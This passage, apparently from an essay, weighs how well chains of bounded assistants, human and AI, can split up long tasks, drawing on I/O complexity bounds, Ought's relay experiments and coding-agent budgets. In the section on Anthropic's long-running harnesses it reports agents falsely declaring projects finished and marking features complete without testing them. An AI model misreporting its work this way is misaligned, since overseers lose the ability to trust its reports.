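Their argument can be illustrated with a memory that holds 10,000 numbers. We can divide the calculation into stretches of 20,000 loads each. During one stretch the processor can use at most 30,000 different numbers, the 10,000 already in memory and the 20,000 it loads. Each multiplication can be represented as a small cube inside a large one, and the numbers it uses from A, B and the answer as its shadows on three walls. A solid with small shadows can't have a large volume. By a theorem of Loomis and Whitney, the processor can do at most √(xyz) multiplications with x numbers from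 A, y from B and z from the answer. This limit is highest when it uses 10,000 of each, which allows a million multiplications, or 50 per load. A billion multiplications therefore take roughly 20 million loads.

Blocks of side 57 reach a bit more than half of this limit. Smith and colleagues come much closer by keeping a 99-by-99 block of the answer in memory and loading only 99 numbers from a column of A and 99 from a row of B at a time. Each step does 9,801 multiplications for 198 loads, or 49.5 per load.

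Other calculations gain more or less from extra memory. Hong and Kung compared several of them by the amount of work per transfer. Leaving out constant factors, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 places in fast memory has these effects:

| Calculation | Work per transfer grows like | Gain from 100 times the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by repeatedly comparing neighbours | S | 100 times |
| Ordinary matrix multiplication | √S | 10 times |
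| Fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies | log S | 1.5 times |
| "Snake-like" grid | constant | none |

In the snake-like grid, moving two places along a row leads to a result that depends on every other row. Extra memory doesn't help until the memory can hold a number from every row at once. If a research problem were like this, assistants who could keep half of it in mind would do no better than those who could keep a tenth. That would support the skeptics' case, but nobody in the debate has shown that a research problem has this form.

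These limits also apply only to a particular method of calculation. Volker Strassen found a way to multiply large matrices with fewer multiplications, and *Spectral Lower Bounds on the I/O Complexity of Computation Graphs* (2019) recounts that researchers had to prove a separate bound for it. So if one way of dividing up a problem forces assistants to re-read a great deal, another may not.

### Do two lists have an item in common?

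Some tasks have limits that hold for every method. Suppose a chain of assistants must read two lists in order, one after the other, and decide whether any item is on both. The items come from a catalogue of n items, and each assistant can pass on only a note of s bits. If the assistants may go through both lists p times, p × s must be at least proportional to n.

With a single reading, the note must hold everything the remaining assistants will know about the first list when they start on the second. There are 2ⁿ possible first lists. If the note has only n − 1 bits, there are half as many possible notes, so two different lists must lead to the same note. One of them contains an item that the other doesn't, say a kettle. If the second list contains only a kettle, the right answer is yes in one case and no in the other, but the remaining assistants can't tell which case they are in. They need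 a note of at least n bits, or a million bits for a catalogue of a million items.

With p readings, the note passes between the two lists 2p − 1 times. Consider only the cases in which the second list contains exactly the items missing from the first, so that the right answer is no. There are again 2ⁿ of them. Suppose two of these cases, with first lists F and G, produced the same notes every time the chain moved between the lists. If we then gave the chain F together with G's second list, everyone would see the same items and the same incoming notes as in one of the two original cases, and the chain would again answer no. The same would happen with G and F's second list. But F and G differ, so some item is on one and missing from the other. If it is on F, then it is also on G's second list, and the answer for that pair should have been yes. Every case therefore needs its own series of notes,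 which is possible only if

(2p − 1) × s ≥ n.

For a million items and ten readings, the note must have at least about 53,000 bits. About 100,000 bits are enough if the chain checks a different tenth of the catalogue on each reading. Roughgarden explains that the memory must still be at least proportional to n/p even if the readers may toss coins and give the wrong answer a third of the time.

Computer scientists often use this result to show that other problems are hard. *Permutation patterns in streams* (2025) applies it to finding patterns in the order of a list. In *Space Complexity Dichotomies for Subgraph Finding Problems in the Streaming Model* (2026), the readers work very much like a chain. Each reader works through one block of the input and passes the memory to the next. The last reader passes it back to the first for another round.

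The proof depends on several conditions that may not hold for real assistants. First, the assistants have to read the lists in order. If they could look up any item in either list directly, they could go through the catalogue one item at a time, using up to two million lookups and a note of only about 20 bits to mark their place.

The limit is also a worst-case limit. If separate coin tosses decide whether each item in a catalogue of only 100 goes on each of two lists, the lists will have nothing in common less than once in a trillion times. An assistant could answer that they share an item without reading either list. In the hard cases, the lists share at most one item, which could be anywhere.

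Finally, a task may need more memory if its answer must be exact. Counting exactly the different items in a long list requires memory that grows in proportion to the list or the catalogue of possible items, whichever is smaller. But Roughgarden describes a method that estimates the number to within a few percent, with a small chance of failure, using memory that grows only logarithmically. An assistant that needs to know roughly how many approaches have failed may be able to work from a far shorter note than one that must avoid repeating any of them.

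### When a computer does nothing but fetch

In the 1960s, computers began to run several programs at once by dividing each program into pages, with some in main memory and the rest on a magnetic drum or disk. A program that needed a missing page had to wait while the machine fetched it. Denning (1967), in *The Working Set Model for Program Behavior*, defined a program's *working set* as the pages it had used most recently. Programs tend to keep using the same few pages for a while, so the working set is a good guide to what a program will need next. A new assistant in a chain has no record of recent use, so her working set is harder to predict.

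If there isn't enough memory for the working sets of all the programs, each program keeps pushing out pages that another is about to need. The machine then spends almost all its time fetching pages, which engineers called *thrashing*. Denning (1968), in *Thrashing*, gave a formula for the share of a program's time that goes to useful work. If a fraction m of its requests are for missing pages, and each of these takes T times as long to fetch as an ordinary request takes to serve, the share is

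1/(1 + mT).

For a fast drum, T was about 10,000. A program that missed a page once in 100,000 requests therefore spent 91% of its time on useful work. That share fell to 50% at one miss in 10,000 requests and 9% at one in 1,000.

Suppose twenty equal programs just fit into memory, and each misses a page once in 100,000 requests. If the operator adds one more program, every program loses about a twenty-first of its pages. By Denning's estimate, about one request in 21 is then for a missing page, and the useful share falls from 91% to 0.2%. The estimate is rough because it treats all of a program's pages as equally likely to be needed, but it shows how a small shortage of memory can nearly stop all work. His remedy was to start a program only when there is room for its whole working set, and make the others wait.

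In a later column for Communications of the ACM, Denning applied the idea to people with too many tasks, though he noted that the analogy isn't perfect. He also distinguished thrashing from the overhead of switching tasks, and both can occur in chains. Longer turns reduce the switching overhead. But if the next piece of work requires a person to keep more in mind than she can, she will go back and forth between pages of the notes however long her turn is. She needs a smaller piece of work or better notes.

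An exercise in the column shows how much switching slows people down. People time themselves writing "I am a great multitasker" on one line and the numbers from 1 to 20 on another, then do it again, alternating between one letter and one number. Most take more than twice as long the second time. Switching after every five is faster, but still slower than finishing one line before starting the other. People also find it easier to resume a task if they stopped at a natural break, but an assistant in a chain often can't choose when to stop.

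### Summaries, indexes and language models

*The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) applies the ideas of working sets and thrashing to language models. A model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, corresponds to main memory. Mason built a program that removes older material from the window and leaves a line in its place, such as one giving a file's name, its size and a reminder to read it again if needed.

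In one session of 681 turns, the program removed material 680 times and the model requested something back 659 times. Three small files went in and out repeatedly. The session ended when the model reached a limit on the number of requests, not when it ran out of room. In a more ordinary session, the program removed four files and the model needed only one of them again, a plan for the whole session. Mason's remedy was that once the model asked for a file back, the file stayed in the window until somebody changed it. These records come from a single heavy user, so they show that thrashing can happen to a language model but not how often.

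Unlike a computer, which can keep a page in main memory without processing it, a language model has to process its whole window at every turn. By Mason's count, keeping a 5,000-token file for 20 turns means processing 100,000 tokens, while reading it again once means processing only 5,000. This count ignores the savings when a provider can reuse earlier processing, but dropping a file and reading it again may still take less processing than keeping it in the window. A bigger window isn't a complete solution either. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) distinguishes the length of text a model accepts from the amount it can use effectively, which may be much smaller, just as a computer may have far more addresses than memory.

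Unlike the processor in the pebble game, which can only keep a number or put it away, assistants can also write an index or replace ten pages with one sentence. The lines that Mason's program left worked as an index even across a handoff. When a fresh run of the model took over a session, it wrote, without being instructed to, that it would re-read the files it needed before starting.

Unlike an index, a summary may not keep the original within reach. Mason's program also lets a model replace a stretch of conversation with its own summary of the results, without storing the original. The two lists are an extreme example of what can go wrong. If the note is too short, two different first lists can produce the same note, and the difference between them may be what matters for the second list. A codebreaker's notes have the same problem if they record only that reading Q as T didn't work, and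 a later reader needs to know why.

Whether this matters much in research depends on what later assistants turn out to need, which we can't learn from the proofs. The proofs start with a task that is already defined, and in the pebble game the whole calculation is laid out in advance, while a researcher discovers much of what she needs as she works. Skeptics who think that research has wide state are in effect assuming that it resembles the problem of the two lists. Optimists have to assume that it is more like adding up numbers, or at least like multiplying matrices, where a good arrangement of the work avoids most of the re-reading.

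## What happened when people solved problems in relay?

Goldhaber and Evans ran their relay experiment from September to November 2018 and wrote it up in 2020. The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 Project Euler puzzles, worked on them for a total of 48 hours, and solved four.

At ten minutes a turn, 48 hours is 288 turns, or about seven turns (72 minutes) for each of the 40 puzzles. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. One puzzle took 41 turns, which leaves about six for each of the others, and 15 puzzles never had more than five players.

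Most of these chains were too short to show what a long chain can do. Four solved puzzles out of 40 would be unsurprising whether or not the players helped each other. If each player had made four minutes of net progress, seven turns would have covered 28 minutes of solo work, which is enough for only the easiest puzzles. Such a chain has an overhead factor of only 2.5, though, and would finish every puzzle if enough people joined it. If the players had been no use to each other, a few of the fastest might still have solved a puzzle within a single turn.

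Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient at these puzzles than ordinary work. They wrote "probably" because they hadn't compared the two rigorously and because players might get better at dividing up problems with practice. A fairly small group of players did much of the work, spread thinly across the 40 puzzles, and most of the others tried only a few. Ought, which reported on the experiment after 281 turns, added that the players' skill varied a lot and that some couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either. This makes it hard to tell which failures came from splitting up the work.

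### Four of the puzzles

The most successful chain worked on a puzzle called Prize Strings. A school gives a prize to any child who is late at most once and never absent three days running, and the puzzle asks how many different 30-day attendance records would win. Three players solved it in three turns, or at most half an hour, which is about as fast as one person could be expected to solve it.

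The puzzle suits a relay because a solver can build the records one day at a time. To tell whether she can add another absence or a late arrival to a record, she needs to know only whether the child has already been late and how many days in a row the child has just missed. That gives six kinds of record. A player who sees this can write down six running totals and the rule for updating them, and the next player can turn the rule into a program without thinking about schools or prizes.

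On a second puzzle, Empty Chairs, seven people gradually improved a solution that needed a lot of mathematics, but they didn't finish. In a third, A Scoop of Blancmange, the task was to find the area under part of a jagged curve to eight decimal places. After 13 turns the answer was wrong by one in the last place. Project Euler accepts only the exact answer, so this counts as a failure, although the participants must have done nearly all the work. Counting solved puzzles therefore understates what the chains achieved. But some of the 13 turns apparently achieved nothing, since the step-by-step record Goldhaber and Evans published shows only the turns that changed the state of the problem.

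Only the chain of 41 players is long enough to provide much evidence about the effect of length. Its puzzle, Pandigital Step Numbers, asks how many numbers below 10⁴⁰ use all ten digits and have neighbouring digits that always differ by exactly one. The players made substantial progress. Their program used ten yes-or-no flags to record which digits a number had used so far, but one line wrongly set the flag for the first digit to "no", and nobody found the mistake. The chain used almost seven hours in total, at least four and a half times as long as Goldhaber and Evans expected a single player to need for any of the puzzles.

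This example strongly supports the skeptics. Finding the bug required understanding both the puzzle and the program. By then the program was too long and complicated for most people to understand in ten minutes, so a 42nd player would have faced the same difficulty as the 41st.

However, a player could have discovered that something was wrong without understanding the program. A ten-digit number that uses all ten digits must use each one once, so its digits can never reverse direction, and the only such number is 9876543210. The correct count for ten-digit numbers is therefore one, but the faulty program would have given zero because it missed the 9. Working this out and running the test would have taken a few minutes and given the next player a much smaller case to debug. So the chain was stuck partly because of how its members used their turns, and a player in the habit of running such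 tests might have freed it.

### What the players learned to write down

Early on, the players began to label their notes with square brackets and cross out dead ends, so that newcomers could see which parts of the document to skip. When the document for a puzzle called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence became a mess, some players used their whole turns to clean it up and write clear next steps. Players wrote this strategy down in at least one document.

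Ought listed three strategies that seemed to help. Players could spend part of their turn simplifying the document and restating the problem for the next person. They could write tests for parts of the solution. They could also keep a task list that separated tasks ready to start from those still too vague. Ought didn't claim to have learned anything substantial about which ways of dividing up a problem work best.

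These habits conflict with a programmer's natural desire to get as far as possible with the puzzle. People tended to need several attempts to get a feel for making a small contribution and leaving things in better order, and someone who joins for one turn doesn't get that practice. Players also couldn't know whether the strangers before them had made mistakes, and sometimes they had. Ought responded by starting experiments with small, steady teams.

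The player who remembered spending whole turns reading said that taking over from other people felt much like returning to his or her own work after a break. Without notes on what to do next, picking up the work took extra time and effort. The player thought that splitting off self-contained pieces, such as the fast test for prime numbers, helped more than tidying did, but said this wasn't always possible, for example when finding bugs.

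A reader suggested telling one player in every few to spend all their time organising the notes. Otherwise, a player might read the document hoping to write code, get frustrated, and decide to reorganise it only when most of her time had gone. The experiment didn't test this. In a later comment that is evidently his own, Goldhaber said he had gained a lot of intuitions about designing software and strategies. He didn't think the experiment showed much about whether people can solve problems in small pieces, because the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could each have caused the poor results.

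### Did it fail for the reasons critics expected?

John Wentworth thinks anyone with a job should have predicted how the experiment went. In a post he described as an intentionally one-sided rant, he wrote that a participant had told him the shared document was mostly useless, people spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work, and little of the progress accumulated. The participant said that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn.

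If this is right, even the four successes are not evidence in favour of chains. But the account is secondhand, and Wentworth wasn't sure of the details (he remembered turns of five minutes). He thought it basically matched the official write-up, but Goldhaber and Evans describe players who quickly built on each other's work on Prize Strings and steadily improved a solution on Empty Chairs. They also expected even the easiest puzzles to take one person 20 minutes, so anyone who solved one in a single turn must have been unusually quick. With only four solved puzzles, one such player could account for most of the successes. The records of each turn would show whether each puzzle was solved in a single turn or over several.

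Rohin Shah, who is much more hopeful than Wentworth about splitting up problems, also predicted the result, and did so before anyone had played. Shlegeris had proposed the game with a puzzle about cube numbers that he was 75% confident he could solve in five hours. Shah expected a relay to be more than 50 times slower, which would mean over 250 hours and 1,500 players. His intuition was that a relay would never succeed unless one player happened to be an expert who could solve the whole puzzle in ten minutes. He knew this ignored clever strategies players might develop, but thought those would take a long time to appear.

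He was more optimistic about a puzzle that takes one person 45 minutes, because a player should be able to explain an approach in less than ten minutes. But he still found it plausible that the fifth person would ignore the first four, see the answer and explain the method for others to program. That is close to what Wentworth heard. Shah later said he would have been significantly more optimistic with 30-minute turns, even on somewhat harder problems.

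So a defender of the general idea expected this trial to go badly, and its failure gave him little reason to change his mind. Shah also recalled, without being certain, that Ought liked to test the hardest cases to find the approach's weaknesses. Someone in another discussion similarly thought that Ought looked for trials that could show the approach would work, rather than trials that could rule it out. This is a fair reason not to read too much into a failure. It also means that optimists can't count the trial as support, and critics may reasonably ask what result would have made optimists doubt the approach.

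Wentworth's confidence came mainly from ordinary working life. He said people at technology companies know that humans are bad at dividing up intellectual work. He gave the example of a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer who knows the law. Together they will usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer, even though people have had centuries to get better at this and plenty of money to gain. A commenter with experience of engineering teams agreed. He said ten people can design a better device than one person can, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with much the same understanding, and that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would wreck the project.

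Another commenter objected that companies obviously achieve things no individual could. Wentworth answered that a hundred people working for a month have a hundred times as much labour as one person, and that the question is whether they can do as much when nobody does a large part of the work alone. This is the right comparison, and it is why the overhead factor counts everyone's time. But optimists already accept that heavy splitting is wasteful. Companies also have little reason to find out how far splitting could go, since they can let people stay on a project and talk to each other, which takes less work than writing everything down for strangers.

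Shah thought that chains of AI assistants would have an advantage over companies. If every assistant is the same model, its developers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to all of them, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth agreed, and added that if so much depends on such methods, testing them on people should be a high priority. The relay tested nearly the opposite situation, since most of its players were new and had no agreed method.

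### Ninety seconds per question

Ought was also running trials with a tree of assistants. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI (a research institute that works on AI alignment) and similar organisations. In six of them, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. A participant saw one question at a time and could answer it or write smaller questions for others. Each visit to a question usually lasted 90 seconds, which isn't enough to read a long passage and think about it.

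Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in relay. If the questions that took one person longest also took longest in relay, the overhead factor was at least 12. The one to two hours probably count everyone's time added together, because in one session the group answered five questions within the hour, which allows at most two person-hours for each. Because the sessions were short, participants solved only a few of the questions they tried, but Ought was confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time.

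That would put these trials on the optimists' side, as cases where splitting takes a lot of effort but works. But an SAT passage is a fixed text containing all the necessary information, and nobody has to invent anything. Ought itself doubted that the sessions had reached the really hard part of the problem. Its overall impression was that splitting up the work was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

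The ninety-second limit made people frantic, and Ought suspected that this made the task harder than necessary. Ought became more interested in limiting how much each person could read and write, for instance to 400 characters, and letting them think for longer. Reading 400 characters won't take up a whole turn, but the working set may not fit in that space.

To save time, Ought also added what it called *oracles*, participants with the full background and no time limit. They answered the sub-questions that everyone expected to be easy to split, and left the more doubtful ones to the restricted participants. If a group had to decide whether the narrator of a story trusts her brother, for example, an oracle could report what happens in the third paragraph, and the restricted participants would judge what it implies about trust. This is an efficient way to look for where splitting fails. But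 the total time no longer measures the overhead of a complete tree, and the trial depends on the organisers being right about which parts are easy.

### The demonstrations Christiano expected

Christiano's forecast is another way to judge how the research went. In the comments under *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he predicted that good demonstrations of splitting up hard tasks would appear within one to two years.

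He didn't expect anyone to carry out the whole of a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation in tiny pieces. Machine learning might automate many of the pieces, but he thought this would have to wait for much stronger models. Alternatively, people could write out the top levels of the reasoning and have ordinary humans answer the questions below directly. If a critic doubted that some answer could come from small steps, the group would expand that part in detail. In Yudkowsky's example, a critic might challenge the step at which someone who knows only algebra realises that slopes are worth studying. A demonstration would be convincing if the group could meet each challenge, even though it would have expanded only a small part of the whole.

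The progress he could point to two years later was on physics questions. He considered these easier than the questions under discussion, which were themselves easier than inventing the optimisation method. He would have counted enough success on the physics questions as meeting the spirit of his forecast, but he didn't achieve that either.

He said that he had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done, but that others should draw their own conclusions. He also invited readers to come back after another year and, if things didn't look much better on these easy cases, to treat that as further evidence. To his credit, this gives skeptics a definite test to hold him to. The missed forecast counts against the optimists, because people who knew the approach well and wanted it to succeed couldn't produce the examples they expected. It is weaker evidence than a failed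 demonstration, because slow progress may come from a shortage of staff as well as from the problem itself.

### Programmers who return to their own code

Relay players took over from strangers, but studies of interrupted programmers show how long catching up takes even when the earlier work is one's own. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber analysed 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers and surveyed 414 more. Programmers started programming again within a minute of returning in only 10% of the sessions, and made their first edit without looking at other places in the code in only 7%. Parnin later put the usual delay before the first edit at 10 to 15 minutes.

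That is at least as long as a relay player's entire turn. If catching up took 12 minutes and the handoff took no time, a chain with ten-minute turns would never make progress. The overhead factor would be only 1.25 with one-hour turns and about 1.03 with eight-hour turns. These figures support Shah's preference for longer turns, and the view of the commenters who trusted scientists with a week far more than scientists with ten minutes.

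The comparison is rough. A relay player has less to read, because professional programmers work on much larger programs than a Project Euler puzzle needs. But all of it is new to her, while the returning programmer needs only to be reminded. Some of the delay may also be useful work. If a programmer spends ten minutes working out why something crashes and then changes one line, those ten minutes were useful, but the recording looks the same as if she had only been catching up.

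The survey found that programmers leave themselves reminders, much as the relay players did. Some keep notes, and some look at a list of their recent changes. Others deliberately leave an error where they stopped, so the program won't run until they go back there. This takes a few seconds and shows the next person exactly where to begin, but it works best for someone who still remembers why that place mattered.

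### A wheel that nobody understood

An experiment by Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi, published in 2019, gives the optimists better evidence. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide towards the hub or the rim. Participants worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts, then passed their last two arrangements and the resulting speeds to the next person.

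The wheels got faster from one participant to the next, but the participants didn't get better at predicting which of two wheels would be faster, which was the test of their understanding. A wheel's speed depends on two things. It takes less energy to spin if its weights are near the hub, and it can get a better start if it is heavier on one side and that side is in the right place. People usually noticed at most one of these effects, but the chains still found good wheels by keeping arrangements that worked and changing them a little.

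This result counts against the claim that newcomers must understand earlier work before they can add to it. The participants chose each change themselves rather than following a procedure, so they weren't human transistors either. They could make progress because each handoff contained only two arrangements and two speeds, and because every attempt immediately produced a score. A newcomer who made the wheel worse could see that and go back. The 41 relay players had no such score for a half-finished program, so they could build on a mistake for hours without noticing.

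In a second set of chains, participants could also write the next person a theory of how the wheel worked. This made no noticeable difference to how quickly the wheels improved. Most of the theories were incomplete, and they narrowed what the next person tried. Someone who reads that only the distance from the hub matters will probably move all four weights together and never try an unbalanced wheel. In a relay, a page of explanation can therefore lose the next player more time than she spends reading it, if it leads her to stop looking in the right place.

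The experiment doesn't measure overhead, because nobody made all 25 attempts alone for comparison. A wheel with four weights also has far fewer possible designs than a computer program, and small changes to it usually have small effects. Changing one character in a program can break it completely, and a program may need many correct lines before it gives any output worth scoring. The optimists' hopes for research would be easier to defend if researchers could often get a quick and reliable score for unfinished ideas. The relay players could have made such scores for themselves by writing tests, one of the strategies that seemed to help them.

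## How much of an AI agent's budget goes to catching up?

A coding agent on a long job is usually a chain of bounded assistants, even when it looks like a single worker. The agent consists of a language model and a program that runs it in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's context window. On a long job the window eventually fills up. The program can then either have the model summarise the session and continue from the summary, which programmers call *compaction*, or start a fresh session with only the files and any notes from the last one.

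Each session is a step, and the code, notes and change history are the state. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to engineers working on a project in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

### What it costs a model to read

A person who catches up loses time. A model also uses up money and room in its window, and may lose some accuracy.

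The reading itself takes a model very little time. It processes a whole document in parallel, but has to write one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The pebble game gives a good picture of the difference. To write one token, the computer has to load the model's billions of weights from memory and uses them for that token only, whereas reading a thousand tokens gets a thousand uses out of every weight it loads. (Providers narrow the gap by writing answers for many customers at once.)

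Finding out what to read takes longer, because an agent often has to read one file before it can choose the next one. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on large software projects. Runs with Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, took 58 minutes and 166 turns on average, or about 21 seconds a turn. At that rate, ten turns of searching for the right files take three and a half minutes.

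Prices partly reflect this difference in speed. Providers charge most for output, less for fresh input, and least for *cached* input, which the model has already processed and whose intermediate results the provider has kept (Bai, Huang and colleagues, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, 2026). Caching matters a lot for agents because the model processes its whole window at every turn. Anthropic typically charges five times the fresh input price for an output token and a tenth of the fresh input price for a cached token.

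At these prices, a handoff can save money. Suppose an agent has 150,000 tokens in its window, and one unit is the price of a fresh input token. If the agent carries on, it spends 15,000 units per turn rereading the window from the cache. If it hands over instead, it spends 15,000 rereading the window one last time and another 15,000 writing 3,000 tokens of notes. Its successor spends 60,000 reading the notes and the relevant files, but only 6,000 per turn after that. New material costs the same either way. The handoff pays for itself after ten turns, and after 50 turns the total is 390,000 units instead of 750,000.

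People who stay on a problem remember their earlier work for free, but keeping earlier work in a model's memory costs money at every turn. A chain of sessions can therefore cost less than one continuous session, giving it an overhead factor below one when measured in money.

The discount for cached text doesn't save any room in the context window, though. If the window holds 200,000 tokens, and a new session reads 60,000 and needs 3,000 for its own notes, it has 137,000 left for everything else. This is the formula g = b − r − h again, with tokens instead of minutes. Real repairs can need a lot of material. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Claude Code worked on bugs that each needed changes in several places. Successful repairs put an average of 141,000 tokens of source code and other text into the cache, although some may have been cached more than once.

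It is harder to say how much accuracy a model loses by reading too much. In *SWE-Pruner*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed a small model between an agent and the files it opened. The agent described what it was looking for, and the small model passed on only the lines that seemed relevant. With this filter, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 23% fewer tokens on 500 bug-fixing tasks and solved 360 of them instead of 353. GLM-4.6 used 38% fewer and solved 283 instead of 277. Gains this small could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that leaving out the other lines hurt the agents' performance.

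Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to wrap up tasks too early when its window was nearly full. Anthropic's engineers worked around this by restarting the model with a fresh window, and they now use the episode to show how such workarounds can become outdated as models improve.

### Where the tokens go

Several research teams have broken down what agents spend their budgets on. Bai et al. and Wang et al. studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, but ran it with different agent programs. Peng et al. used much larger tasks. Their agents received a proposal of about 5,000 words for a new feature and had to build it into an existing project. These projects averaged 2.4 million lines of code. They tested 28 combinations of model and agent program on 100 tasks.

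| Study | What it counts | Finding and reading code | Editing | Running and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | turns | 30% | 34% | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues | all tokens | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Peng and colleagues | fresh input tokens | 52% | 20% | 26% |

The first two rows differ greatly, although the model and the tasks were the same. One reason is that a turn spent opening a long file brings in far more tokens than a turn spent changing one line. The categories also differ. If an agent opens a file in the middle of debugging, Bai and colleagues count the turn as part of the fix, while Wang and colleagues count it as reading. So the 76% doesn't mean the agent had only a quarter of its budget left for useful work.

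The share of reading also depends on the stage of a project. *Tokenomics* (2026) examines a system in which several agents develop software together. Input made up 7% of the tokens when the agents wrote the first version of the code, but 61% during testing.

Output tokens are a somewhat better guide to effort, because each one takes more time and costs more than an input token. In Peng and colleagues' tests, an average run read 1.6 million fresh input tokens and wrote 146,000 output tokens. If output tokens were priced at five times the input rate, they would make up almost a third of the cost of these tokens. Finding the right code also took the largest share of the output, at 45%, compared with 35% for editing it.

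Most of that still counts as solo work, not catching up, because these agents were the first to work on their tasks. The figures are a rough estimate of how much catching up a later session would have to do if its predecessor left no useful notes.

Peng and colleagues also came close to testing what perfect notes would do. They gave three of the agents a list of the files in the human developers' solution and a specification of the interfaces between its parts. Claude Opus 5 then solved 34 of the 100 tasks instead of 14, GPT-5.6 Sol 25 instead of 3, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 17 instead of 1. Opus 5 took about as many turns as before (168 instead of 166), and DeepSeek took about 55 more. So this information let the agents get much further in a run but didn't make the runs much shorter. However, it was more than a good handoff would contain, because the specification settled design decisions the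 agents would otherwise have had to make.

Some reading achieves very little. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on the same problem and ranked the runs by cost. The second-cheapest runs succeeded slightly more often than the cheapest, but more expensive runs brought no further improvement. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. This doesn't show that rereading causes failure, because an agent that is lost will probably both reread and fail.

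### How Anthropic prepares a job for the next session

Anthropic designed its setup for long jobs in response to failures by agents. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, an outside summary that shares the original's title, describes three of these failures. Agents tried to build everything at once, ran out of room halfway, and left broken code without an explanation. Agents in later sessions saw how much was already built and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing that they worked from beginning to end.

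The remedy begins with a session that only does setup. Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary in Chinese, explains that this session turns the user's request into a structured list of more than 200 features. The session also opens a progress log, saves a first version of the code and writes a script that starts the software.

The guide *Initializer + Coding Agent* sets the same routine for every later session. The agent checks which folder it is in, then reads the history of saved versions, the progress log and the feature list, in that order. It picks the unfinished feature with the highest priority, builds only that one, and tests it in a web browser as a user would. Then it saves the code with a description of the change and updates the log. It should leave the code in good enough order to merge.

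This is close to what Ought's relay players worked out for themselves, with a task list, tests and clear next steps. The feature list makes it harder to mistake an unfinished project for a finished one, and working on one feature at a time puts the handoff at a natural break. Both depend on the job splitting into features that each fit in one session. A decision that affects fifty features at once, such as how to store user data, doesn't belong to any one item on the list.

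Anthropic later tried dividing the roles further, with one agent planning, another building and a third evaluating the result. The three agents produced complete applications in sessions lasting several hours.

### A compiler in 2,000 sessions

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes a much longer chain. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. Whenever a session ended, a fresh one took its place. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the compiler had 100,000 lines and could build a working version of the Linux operating system.

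The sessions used two billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, and cost just under $20,000. The average session used about a million input tokens and 70,000 output tokens, and cost about $10. Carlini doesn't say whether the input figure includes cached reads. The average session lasted at most about 2.7 hours, even if the agents ran around the clock.

Each session accounts for only about 50 lines of the finished compiler. If a line takes ten tokens, that is about 500 of the 70,000 tokens the agent wrote in the session. The rest went on reasoning, commands, tests, documentation, and code that later sessions changed or removed. Lines of code don't measure net progress, but they show how little of an agent's output can end up in the finished product.

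The project is good evidence for the optimists. At ten tokens a line, the compiler alone comes to about a million tokens, and the sessions wrote 140 times as much while building it. No single session could have held that much text. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

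Still, Carlini had to work to limit how much of each session went to catching up. He found that an agent starting a new session spent "significant time orienting itself", especially on large projects, and told the agents to keep detailed progress notes. His tests printed only a few lines and sent the rest to a file, with each error on one line so that agents could search for it. Agents could also run a quick version with 1% or 10% of the tests.

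Carlini also noticed that agents often wrote new code for things the compiler could already do. A session can read less by not looking for existing code, but the project then contains duplicate code that adds to what later sessions have to read. He assigned one agent to merge duplicates.

The agents got stuck when they started on Linux. A test suite has hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could take a different one. Linux was a single task, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them going again by having GCC, an established compiler, build most of Linux while the new compiler built only a random selection of files. If the result failed, the fault had to be in that selection, and the agents could narrow it down further. This gave them a reliable score for an unfinished program, which the 41 relay players lacked. The method depended on having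 a working compiler to compare with, and most research problems don't come with a finished solution of that kind.

Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from saving such changes. He tried hard to remove several remaining limitations but didn't fully succeed. He doesn't report how often changes broke earlier work, but these setbacks look like the kind that can stop a chain just short of its goal. Earlier models also failed sooner. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real project. The number of sessions probably mattered less than how capable each one was, although Carlini didn't compare the models on equal budgets.

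### A million lines in eleven days

In a second long project, newcomers needed to know very little. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the language Zig and wanted to move all 535,496 lines to Rust, a language that rules out many common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he reports that AI agents did this in eleven days, with about 64 sessions running at once at the peak. Like Carlini, Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so both accounts come from the company whose models did the work.

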